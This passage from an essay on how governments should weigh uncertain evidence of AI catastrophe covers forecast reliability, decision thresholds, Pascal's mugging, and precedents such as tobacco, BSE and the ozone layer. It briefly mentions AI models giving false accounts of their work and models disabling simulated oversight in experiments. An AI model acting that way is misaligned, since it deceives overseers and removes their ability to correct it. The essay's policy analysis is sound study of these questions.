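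These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, chance would affect both their scores in much the same way, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If the judge used only questions on which they disagreed, about 1,000 would be enough, because around five of the events would happen where G had predicted ten. So the judge could in principle detect a habit of exaggerating small risks. The difficulty is finding a thousand questions similar enough to human extinction for the result to apply to it, and Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right about this.

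They don't have this objection to forecasts of what AI will be able to do, because the events being forecast are neither unique nor rare and happen soon enough to check the forecasts. Narayanan is also a co-author of Murphy and colleagues' paper.

### What follows if the numbers are unreliable

Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that every policy already rests on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than unacknowledged ones. This is partly persuasive, because a decision does imply something about the probability of an outcome. But it usually implies only that the probability is above or below some level, so a government may not need to choose between 3% and 5%.

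Wide disagreement is not evidence that the risk is low. Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics put the risk at 0.12%, and their concerned group put it at 20%. An official who gives each group an even chance of being right should estimate the risk at about 10%. Even an official who is 90% sure that the sceptics are right should estimate it at 2.1%, more than 17 times the sceptics' figure. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that these weights are guesses too. But an official would need to be almost certain that the concerned group is wrong to end up near 0.12%, and unreliable forecasts cannot justify that certainty.

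Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk. For instance, people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and under some scoring rules a forecaster who calls something impossible receives an unlimited penalty if it happens. They say there are also reasons for underestimation, but omit them because they place the burden of evidence on people who want restrictions. An official who wants the best available estimate needs to consider both sets of reasons.

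Another problem, raised by a reader of their essay, is that the probability depends on what people do about the risk. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth, the chance of extinction might be low because governments would try to deflect it, but it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection for that reason. The three concerned participants who became more hopeful because politicians were paying attention had given estimates of this kind. If politicians relaxed on hearing those estimates, the participants would lose their reason for hope. Saeri and colleagues partly avoid the problem by asking experts about two futures. The average probability of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12% when the experts imagined that governments and companies made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks.

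### Separating evidence from ignorance

A single probability also doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes asking for more than one number. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by the visible sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one side definitely has a star, so the degree to which the evidence supports a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures the person's ignorance about the die.

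Lohn would divide an expert's view of AI risk into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance, with the three adding up to 100%. If one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain, a policymaker's conclusion should depend on how much of the remaining 85% and 80% is ignorance and how much is certainty that no catastrophe will happen.

If they meant "I don't know", neither has given any evidence against a catastrophe, so Plausibility is 100%. Belief is 1 minus the product of their degrees of ignorance, 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If they meant "I am certain it won't happen", their agreement that there will be a catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%, and their agreement that there won't be one is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%. The remaining 29% is contradiction. Yager's rule counts contradiction as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility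 of 32%. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest, so both become 3/71, or about 4%.

The same two answers can therefore produce a Belief of 32% or 3%. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful for people who read the same papers. Lohn offers a method for shared evidence that works more like an average, but admits that the methods can give strange results and that the inputs are still attempts to quantify the unknowable.

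High Plausibility also needs careful handling because it requires only a lack of evidence against a claim, so almost any frightening claim that nobody has investigated will have it. When experts give a probability, Lohn advises officials to also ask, separately, how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. This avoids most of these difficulties. The ministry official could put both questions to the institute that predicts a loss of control, without doing any of the mathematics.

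### What researchers might agree on

Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS organise scientific consensus on AI policy. This would go further than a poll because participants would have to work through their disagreements. He suggests trying a year-round working group, a special track for papers that try to build consensus, and conference debates with surveys before and after. His model is the IPCC, whose authors reach agreement by discussion instead of voting and use standard terms for uncertainty.

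NeurIPS has the advantage of size, with more than 16,000 people attending in person in 2024. It also depends heavily on money from AI companies, which have an interest in the outcome. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this the way it handles conflicts of interest among reviewers. That may be optimistic, since a reviewer with a conflict can step aside from one paper, while a sponsor's interest extends to the whole subject.

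A consensus process could also be badly suited to assessing extinction risk. Bommasani acknowledges criticism that the IPCC focuses on expected outcomes, where its authors can agree on numbers, and so may omit or play down extreme ones. He notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A similar body for AI might therefore say little about extinction because its members couldn't agree, and a government could mistake that for evidence that the risk is low.

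Bommasani's own examples are more modest. He would like researchers to agree on which tests of AI systems are trustworthy, and on how a law should identify the models it covers, for instance by the amount of computing used to train them. People can settle such questions without agreeing on a probability of doom. Agreement on tests might also help with the larger dispute. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study said that a demonstration of dangerous abilities would change their minds, but a demonstration will persuade few people if they still disagree about whether the test is sound.

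## How should the stakes change how much evidence is needed?

People leave a building when the fire alarm rings, although most fire alarms are false. They do not need to believe there is a fire, because leaving takes a few minutes and staying could kill them. People disagree more about whether scientists, and the officials who rely on them, should also accept weaker evidence when a mistake would be more serious.

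### Poisons and belt buckles

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should be more confident before declaring that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than before declaring that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the physicists of the Manhattan Project had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

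Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to others. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine might contain live virus. A doctor who plans to vaccinate children needs to be much surer that the batch is safe than a vet who plans to vaccinate pet monkeys. Because a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" cannot serve both, Jeffrey would have the scientist report the probability that the batch is safe and let each of them decide whether to use it.

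A journal editor also decides whether to publish a paper without knowing how officials will use it. An official might use it to justify a small research grant or a national ban, and a single standard for publication cannot be right for both.

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's view. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability also accepts a hypothesis, that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of this kind either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his position. He also conceded that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to derive such probabilities from evidence. Experts who estimate the risk from AI still have no such theory, and their estimates range from a fraction of 1% to 20% or more.

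Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term from Carl Hempel. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists face this risk long before they have any probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxins, a family of toxic pollutants. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 settled disagreements by majority vote, and Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their count.

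Classing every borderline growth as harmless makes dioxins look safer, which may hurt the public if it is wrong, while classing them all as cancer may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because visible liver damage would have revealed which rats had received higher doses. Douglas concludes that scientists should consider the consequences of error when they make such calls. She thinks values help determine how much evidence is enough, but cannot count as evidence for a hypothesis.

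Researchers who test AI systems also have to classify borderline cases. When a model gives a false account of what it has done, they must decide whether to record a deception or a mistake. An official who sees only the final percentage cannot tell how the doubtful cases were classified, and could reasonably ask for the result under both classifications. The official has to make similar judgements when summarising the evidence for a minister. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers, for practical reasons, cannot avoid value judgements.

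### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price has applied this reasoning to AI. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and focus on the risks AI already poses. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) accused the editors of forgetting a basic rule of safety: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He takes no side on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but he objects that the editors dismissed the warnings of leading AI researchers without having comparable expertise to draw on. *Royal Society Open Science* published a peer-reviewed version of *Big Bang, Low Bar* in 2024.

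Price asks what level of risk would be tolerable. NASA's managers told the Challenger commission that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure. The engineers whom physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the commission's report put the chance at about 1 in 100 launches. Commercial aviation is much safer. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the accident rate is roughly one in 10 million flights. Price suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity.

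Airlines can show they meet such a standard because they have records of many millions of flights. Nobody could gather enough evidence to show that the risk from a new technology is below 1 in 10 million, so under this standard nobody could dismiss the risk. That is tolerable if taking a risk seriously means reading about it and paying people to study it. If taking it seriously meant restricting the technology, the standard would justify restricting almost anything new whose critics could describe how it might lead to disaster.

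Price also argues that the burden of proof should be unequal when one kind of error is worse than the other. Criminal courts place the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. He thinks that in the debate over existential risk, it should fall on those who want to set the concern aside. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want to restrict people's freedom. The two positions are compatible if Price's applies to what governments should investigate and Narayanan and Kapoor's applies to what governments should forbid. An official deciding on a particular measure also needs to know its drawbacks.

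### A simple threshold

Jeffrey worked out a small example of how costs and stakes combine. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of looking for it, looking is worthwhile even when the chance of finding it is only 1 in 1,000. A similar calculation works for protection against a danger, using four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the danger is real.
- *L* is the loss if it is real and nobody acts.
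- *C* is the cost of acting, which is the same whether or not the danger is real.
- *e* is the share of the loss that acting prevents.

If the government does nothing, its expected loss is *pL*. If it acts, it pays *C* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, because the measure is only partly effective. Acting is better when *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

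Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and would halve a loss of 1,000 units. Acting is then worthwhile if *p* is above 1/(0.5 × 1,000), or 0.2%, so an official could be more than 99% sure that the danger is imaginary and still be right to act.

### The option of waiting

This calculation assumes that the government must act now or never. Supporters of a peer-review-only rule usually want the government to wait, so the calculation needs a third option. Suppose a review will settle whether the danger is real, and the government will act afterwards if it is. Let *h* be the chance that a real danger becomes unstoppable while the government waits.

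If the danger is not real, waiting costs nothing. If it is real, there is a chance *h* of losing all of *L*, and a chance 1 − *h* that the government acts in time, pays *C* and loses only (1 − *e*)*L*. The expected loss from waiting is therefore

*p* × [*hL* + (1 − *h*)(*C* + (1 − *e*)*L*)].

Acting now is better than waiting when its expected loss, *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, is smaller than this. After cancelling terms, the condition is

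*p* × *h* × *e* × *L* > *C* × (1 − *p*(1 − *h*)).

The left side is the loss the government expects to prevent by acting now. The right side is the cost of acting, minus the part the government would probably have paid later anyway. With the same numbers as before and a 10% chance that the danger becomes unstoppable, the threshold rises from 0.2% to about 2%. The expected losses at three probabilities show why.

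| Probability that the danger is real | Never act | Act now | Wait for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 10.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 5% | 50.0 | 26.0 | 27.5 |

At 1%, acting now is much better than never acting, but waiting is slightly better than acting now. Many people who argue for immediate action on AI compare it only with never acting, which makes their case look stronger than it is. Never acting is the worst choice in two of the three rows. It is not the best choice in any row, because a free and reliable review is always worth having.

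If a measure costs 0.05 units instead of 1, the threshold for acting before the review falls to about 0.1%. With these made-up costs, Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics (at 0.12%) and their concerned group (at 20%) should both support the cheaper measure immediately, but only the concerned group should support the expensive one. People can therefore agree on some precautions while disagreeing greatly about the danger.

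### When the assumptions fail

The model makes waiting look better or worse than it is, depending on which assumptions fail. The most important number is *h*, the chance of the danger becoming unstoppable, and there is hardly any evidence about it. For the measure that costs 1 unit, the threshold is 17% if *h* is 1%, and 0.4% if *h* is 50%. People who disagree about whether to wait for better evidence on AI may disagree more about *h* than about *p*. A longer review increases *h*, so a check that takes a month is worth more than an equally good one that takes a year.

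The model also assumes that review is perfect, but peer reviewers miss things. If a review detects a real danger with probability *d*, the chance that waiting leads to timely action falls from 1 − *h* to *d*(1 − *h*). If the review misses one real danger in five, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.7%. If reviewers also confirm some dangers that are not real, waiting becomes slightly less attractive still, because the government sometimes pays for the measure needlessly even after waiting.

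Another assumption is that nobody loses anything by waiting unless the danger becomes unstoppable. But some measures would bring other immediate benefits that waiting would forgo. If a rule meant to prevent a loss of control also reduced ordinary fraud, and this was worth 0.5 units during the review, the threshold would fall to about 1%. *C* also includes any delay to the benefits of AI. If a measure held up a useful medical tool for a year, the loss could be far greater than the expense of administering the measure.

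Finally, in the model, the government pays the full cost of an early measure even if the review later shows that the danger was not real. If it could repeal the measure at that point, having paid only a tenth of the cost, the threshold would return to 0.2%. This is a good reason to write expiry dates into early measures, but only if legislators would let the measures expire. Bengio and colleagues are concerned that early rules may become entrenched instead.

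### When the argument itself is wrong

All these thresholds depend on *p*, which an official may have taken from a report. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report's estimate is correct only if its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A).

P(X|A), the number in the report, is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(X|¬A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. P(A) and P(¬A) are the probabilities that the argument is sound and that it is flawed.

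Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, but thinks that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, so the reader's total estimate should be about a thousand times the report's.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if readers scrutinised them all as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. In 1954, American scientists expected a nuclear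 test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. In 1999, NASA lost a spacecraft bound for Mars because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric. The 2008 text itself contains an error, as it gives the wrong name for that spacecraft.

Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One influential safety analysis, for a collider at Brookhaven in New York, put the risk from an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the reasoning. The analysis treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but people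 can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Correcting the flaw gave a lower estimate, less than one in a trillion per year.

A safety argument can be mistaken even when there is no danger. How much danger a mistake implies depends on P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. Their figure of 1 in 1,000 is an illustration, and many physicists would choose a far smaller number.

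The formula raises extremely low estimates and lowers extremely high ones. Suppose a paper puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. If the official thinks there is a 5% chance that the paper is flawed, and that the risk is 2% if so, the official's estimate should be about 0.1%, a thousand times the paper's. Now suppose the institute's report puts the chance of AI escaping human control at 60%. If the official thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument is sound, and that the risk is 1% otherwise, the official's estimate should be about 13%.

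Approval by competent reviewers makes a flaw in a paper less likely. This raises P(A) in the formula and moves the official's estimate towards the paper's number, whether that number is alarming or reassuring. An official who requires evidence of danger to be peer-reviewed should therefore also ask who has reviewed the evidence of safety.

### Pascal's mugging

If no argument is certain, perhaps no disaster has a probability of zero, and a large enough loss could then justify any precaution. Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, turns this worry into a short dialogue, using Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the problem. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal reasonably answers that the bigger the promised sum, the less he believes in it. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and reminds Pascal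 that everyone is fallible. Pascal gives the claim a probability of one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, replaces magic with existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells one of Pascal's descendants that humanity will die of a plague unless he buys the stranger a pint from a brewery that uses its profits to make a vaccine. The descendant gives the story a one in a quadrillion chance of being true. But if the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, 10 quadrillion future lives are at stake, so the pint saves an expected ten lives. He objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out from something else first. Even then, the pint saves an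 expected tenth of a life, which is worth more than a pint of beer.

The trick is to make *L* so large that *C* no longer matters in the threshold formula. Philosophers have proposed several defences. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), Russell considers how much it would help Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations. Another defence is to ignore probabilities below some limit. In a 2025 blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the philosopher David Thorstad lists proposed limits from about 1 in 100,000 (the Marquis de Condorcet) to 5 in 10 quadrillion (Bradley Monton). Any such limit is somewhat arbitrary, and a person could get round it by dividing one large risk into many small ones.

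The usual estimates of AI risk are far above most of these limits, but the relevant number is the chance that a measure would prevent a catastrophe, which is smaller than the chance that the danger is real. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. They compare this with the 1 in a million chance of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, where nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet.

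A government can check whether an argument is a Pascal's mugging by counting only people who are alive now. If spending $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction, as Greaves and MacAskill guess, it saves an expected 80,000 of the roughly 8 billion people alive, at $12,500 each. If their guess is a thousand times too high, the price is $12.5 million per life, which is close to what American regulators are willing to pay. The guess could be wrong by more than that, but the case for spending doesn't depend on counting quadrillions of future people. An argument that works only when they are included deserves much more suspicion. Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that leading estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are far too high. One reason is that, like Pascal's descendant at first, they ignore other dangers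 that might end humanity later.

### Precautions that create dangers

The threshold formula also assumes that a precaution can only reduce the risk. But a restriction on careful developers could leave careless ones in the lead, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI would probably make existential risk worse. If *r* is the chance that the measure itself causes a loss as large as *L*, acting is better than doing nothing only when

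(*pe* − *r*) × *L* > *C*.

In the original example, a 0.1% chance that the measure causes the disaster doubles the threshold, from 0.2% to 0.4%. Larger stakes can lower the threshold only so far, because *L* multiplies both the good the measure might do and the harm. However large *L* becomes, *p* must be greater than *r*/*e*, which is 0.2% here. When *L* is very large, the cost of the measure hardly matters, and the official has to judge whether the measure is more likely to prevent the disaster or to cause it.

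Thorstad gave an example in *David Thorstad*, an interview on Pierson and Gibert's podcast. By his account, Yudkowsky once feared that self-replicating nanobots would destroy humanity, thought the only escape was to build a superintelligent AI first, and founded an institute to build one. The institute now warns that such an AI would kill everyone. If Yudkowsky is right today, his earlier precaution would have killed everyone had it succeeded.

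Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* that people who try to secure a long and happy future for humanity also make a long and miserable one more likely, though by a smaller amount. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes might not think the effort is worth that risk.

Some people go further and argue that speculative dangers cancel out, because for any story in which an action saves the world, someone can invent another in which it destroys the world. Philosophers objected to the original Pascal's wager in the same way, by pointing out that there might be a god who punishes believers. Ord and colleagues use this reply themselves to explain why their formula does not forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody knows how dropping a pencil could end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

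Balfour's mugger points out that being able to tell a story on each side does not make the stories equally plausible. For someone who cares only about expected value, even a tiny difference in plausibility would settle the choice. In everyday life nobody can detect such differences, so it is sensible to treat the dangers as equal. For AI there is at least some evidence to compare, including experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight. There is also some evidence about how restrictions affect competition between companies and countries. An official who assumes that the dangers balance without looking at this evidence is making a strong claim without support.

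### Extraordinary claims

Thorstad's main objection is that the numbers in these calculations are too high. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a peer-reviewed journal article, he disputes the idea that AI systems will improve themselves until they are vastly more intelligent than people. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, he argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that people should consider it unlikely until they have some. Another *Summary* of his paper explains that the claim of a long period of accelerating growth is itself extraordinary.

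When Pierson and Gibert asked what makes a claim extraordinary, Thorstad answered that he just meant implausible, which mostly depends on what people believed beforehand. They objected that a prediction in 1750 of Moon landings and the end of smallpox would have sounded absurd, and compared such true predictions to needles in a haystack of false ones. Thorstad agreed that implausible things happen, but replied that people who often mistake false predictions for true ones will end up spending their money on the false ones.

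The demand for extraordinary evidence is compatible with the principle that high stakes lower the bar, because the two apply to different things. The plausibility of a claim determines how much evidence it takes to reach a given probability, while the stakes determine what probability is high enough to act on. If an official initially gives a danger a one in a million chance of being real, it would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million to make the danger more likely than not. Reaching the 0.2% threshold would take a ratio of only about 2,000, and reaching the 2% threshold for acting before a review would take about 20,000. The stakes greatly reduce the evidence required, but a ratio of 2,000 is still far more than a persuasive essay provides.

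Some writers avoid this requirement by starting with a higher probability, which Thorstad calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". He quotes the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. Thorstad replies that nobody is entitled to 1% without an argument, because there are countless strong claims about the distant future and most are incompatible with each other, so most must have tiny probabilities. For example, he would give a probability below 1 in 10^100 to a future in which everyone is tied up and has to listen to Christmas carols forever.

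In a comment on the post, Chappell replied that the 1% was only meant to illustrate how expected value works. They were arguing about the hypothesis that humanity faces unusually high risk now and will be much safer if it survives, and Thorstad had called it "inconclusive" as though that were enough to set it aside. Chappell also considers the carols example far less credible than this hypothesis. He seems right that an inconclusive claim can still matter, and Thorstad seems right that this does not show how probable the claim is.

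Their dispute is less important for governments than it may appear. The argument that preventing extinction would secure an immense future depends on the hypothesis that humanity will later be safe. That hypothesis has little bearing on whether AI might kill people alive now, and the 0.2% threshold doesn't require an immense future, since it is based on a loss only 1,000 times the cost of the measure.

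Thorstad has a separate argument about people alive now. He told Pierson and Gibert that species like ours are hard to kill. Researchers examined asteroids, climate change and nuclear war and found that each was unlikely to cause extinction. Concern then moved to dangers such as advanced AI, for which there is much less evidence. He thinks the earlier results should make people more doubtful about the remaining dangers. That is right to some extent if the same habits of exaggeration produced both the earlier fears and the current ones. But the rarity of large asteroids is not evidence about how AI systems behave, and a danger that is hard to study will lack evidence whether or not it is real.

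Thorstad wants researchers to publish such claims in academic journals before they take them to the public or use them to direct large sums of money. He fears that academics who skip this step rely on a reputation for rigour that they have not earned on this subject. He also believes that lobbying about extinction has done harm by provoking a backlash against all AI regulation. He says that when California's SB 1047 failed, problems such as deepfake pornography were left without proper rules. In fact, California passed laws against sexual deepfakes in the same month that Newsom vetoed the bill. But if campaigning about a speculative danger does make other laws harder to pass, that harm should be counted in *C*, even when the measure itself seems to have few drawbacks.

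## What happened when earlier warnings came before the proof?

How long a government should wait for a review depends partly on how often warnings prove right and how much harm the delay does. Nobody has good figures for AI, so people argue from history instead. Supporters of early action usually cite tobacco or climate change, while opponents cite health scares that came to nothing. Anyone considering a peer-review-only rule also needs to know whether researchers had published the warning in a journal before governments acted. Not all journals used outside reviewers when the older warnings appeared (*Nature* made it routine only in 1973), so for those warnings the nearest equivalent is publication in a scientific journal.

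### Tobacco

In 1950, medical journals in Britain and the United States published studies linking smoking to lung cancer. In the British study, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 709 lung cancer patients with 709 similar patients who had other illnesses. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men with other illnesses. German researchers had published smaller studies in 1939 and 1943 with similar findings.

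In January 1954, American cigarette companies responded to evidence linking smoking to lung cancer with an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers there was no proof that smoking caused the disease, and promised to pay for research. This looked responsible and gave governments a reason to wait. Someone at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo that later became public.

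Tobacco companies could keep asking for proof because nobody could run the decisive experiment, which would mean telling randomly chosen people to smoke for decades. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a paid consultant to the industry, suggested that some people might have genes that made them likelier both to smoke and to get cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that if smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers but smoking doesn't cause it, a hidden cause that explains the difference must be at least nine times as common among smokers. So if 90% of smokers had the genes, at most 10% of non-smokers could have them. Nobody had found a hidden cause that differed that much between the two groups.

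The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. A year later, a cancer doctor still told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", in testimony that Casper and colleagues quote. Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets from 1966 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971.

Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed 17.7 million Americans since 1964, and that efforts to reduce smoking had prevented another 8 million early deaths. The second figure gives some idea of the harm done by waiting from 1950 to 1964 to issue an official warning, although many smokers might have ignored an earlier one.

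### Carbon dioxide

In 1896, Arrhenius calculated in the *Philosophical Magazine*, a leading physics journal, that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 or 6°C. The IPCC's current best estimate is about 3°C. Arrhenius expected the change to take many centuries and later wrote that people in cold countries would enjoy it, so his estimate was more a prediction than a warning.

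By Planned Obsolescence's count, 94 years passed between that paper and the IPCC's first report in 1990. Calling all of them a missed warning would be unfair, because a laboratory experiment in 1900 seemed to show that extra carbon dioxide would make little difference, and most physicists accepted this for decades. The evidence improved after 1958, when Charles Keeling began regular measurements of the gas in Hawaii. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would cause between 1.5 and 4.5°C of warming.

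The delay since then is harder to excuse. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer, whom Casper and colleagues also quote, argued that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but it set no binding limits on emissions. More than half of all carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have occurred since 1990.

By then governments had peer-reviewed papers and a consensus report, but most still did little. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) offers a general explanation. The costs of prevention are usually visible and immediate, and people know who will pay them, whereas the costs of doing nothing tend to come later and fall on people nobody can identify yet.

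### Mad cow disease

British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. For the first half of 1987 officials restricted what the vets could tell others about it, and the first scientific description appeared in the *Veterinary Record* that October. Within months the vets traced the disease to cattle feed made from the remains of other animals. The government banned such feed in July 1988, and in November 1989 it banned the riskiest parts of cattle, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food.

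At that time the danger to people was speculative. A committee of scientists under the zoologist Richard Southwood compared BSE with scrapie, a similar disease that had affected sheep for more than 200 years without apparent harm to people who ate them. In February 1989 the committee judged the risk to humans remote, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

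On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, in ten people. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain. Farmers and officials slaughtered more than 4 million cattle, the European Union banned exports of British beef for over three years, and the crisis cost the government more than £3 billion.

A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000 that ministers had not lied and that most of their measures had been sensible, though some came late and many were badly enforced. It criticised officials for being so anxious to prevent an alarmist over-reaction that they ran a campaign of reassurance. The reassurance undermined the government's own precautions, since a slaughterman who believes beef is safe has little reason to remove every piece of spinal cord. More than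 40,000 cattle born after the feed ban still caught BSE. The inquiry also found that people had treated Southwood's provisional opinion as established fact.

An official who followed the strict peer-review-only rule would have done worse than these ministers. No reviewed paper in 1989 showed that people could catch BSE, so the official would have had no grounds for banning cattle brains from food, and that ban probably saved lives.

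### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from most ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere. Molina and Rowland argued that ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and then loses it in a second reaction, so the same chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

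The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. The bans were cheap because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to hand pumps.

In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16.5%, but by 1984 chemists had corrected some of the reaction rates and the prediction had fallen to 2% to 4%. An official reviewing the spray-can ban that year might reasonably have suspected a false alarm. In May 1985, three British scientists reported in *Nature* that about a third of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The forecasters had missed this because they had left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds.

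In September 1987, 24 countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and they later agreed to stop almost completely. That same month, scientists were still flying through the Antarctic ozone hole to collect the evidence that chlorine caused it. Slides from CHE (2013), an environmental health group, cite a United Nations estimate that action since 1987 will have prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. That estimate depends on a model of what would have happened otherwise, but even a tenth of the benefit would be large compared with the cost of new refrigerators.

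### The pandemic that never came

In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with flu. One refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight march and died. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and some of the others had swine flu, which seemed to be related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. Further tests showed that it had spread to more than 200 recruits. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it.

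This warning came through the CDC rather than a journal. According to Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, the CDC published its findings in its weekly newsletter, a committee of advisers discussed them in March, and a memo then went to the health secretary. Many specialists already expected a pandemic. In February the flu researcher Edwin Kilbourne had predicted one in the *New York Times*, because the last three had come 11 years apart, in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Two intervals are weak evidence of a pattern.

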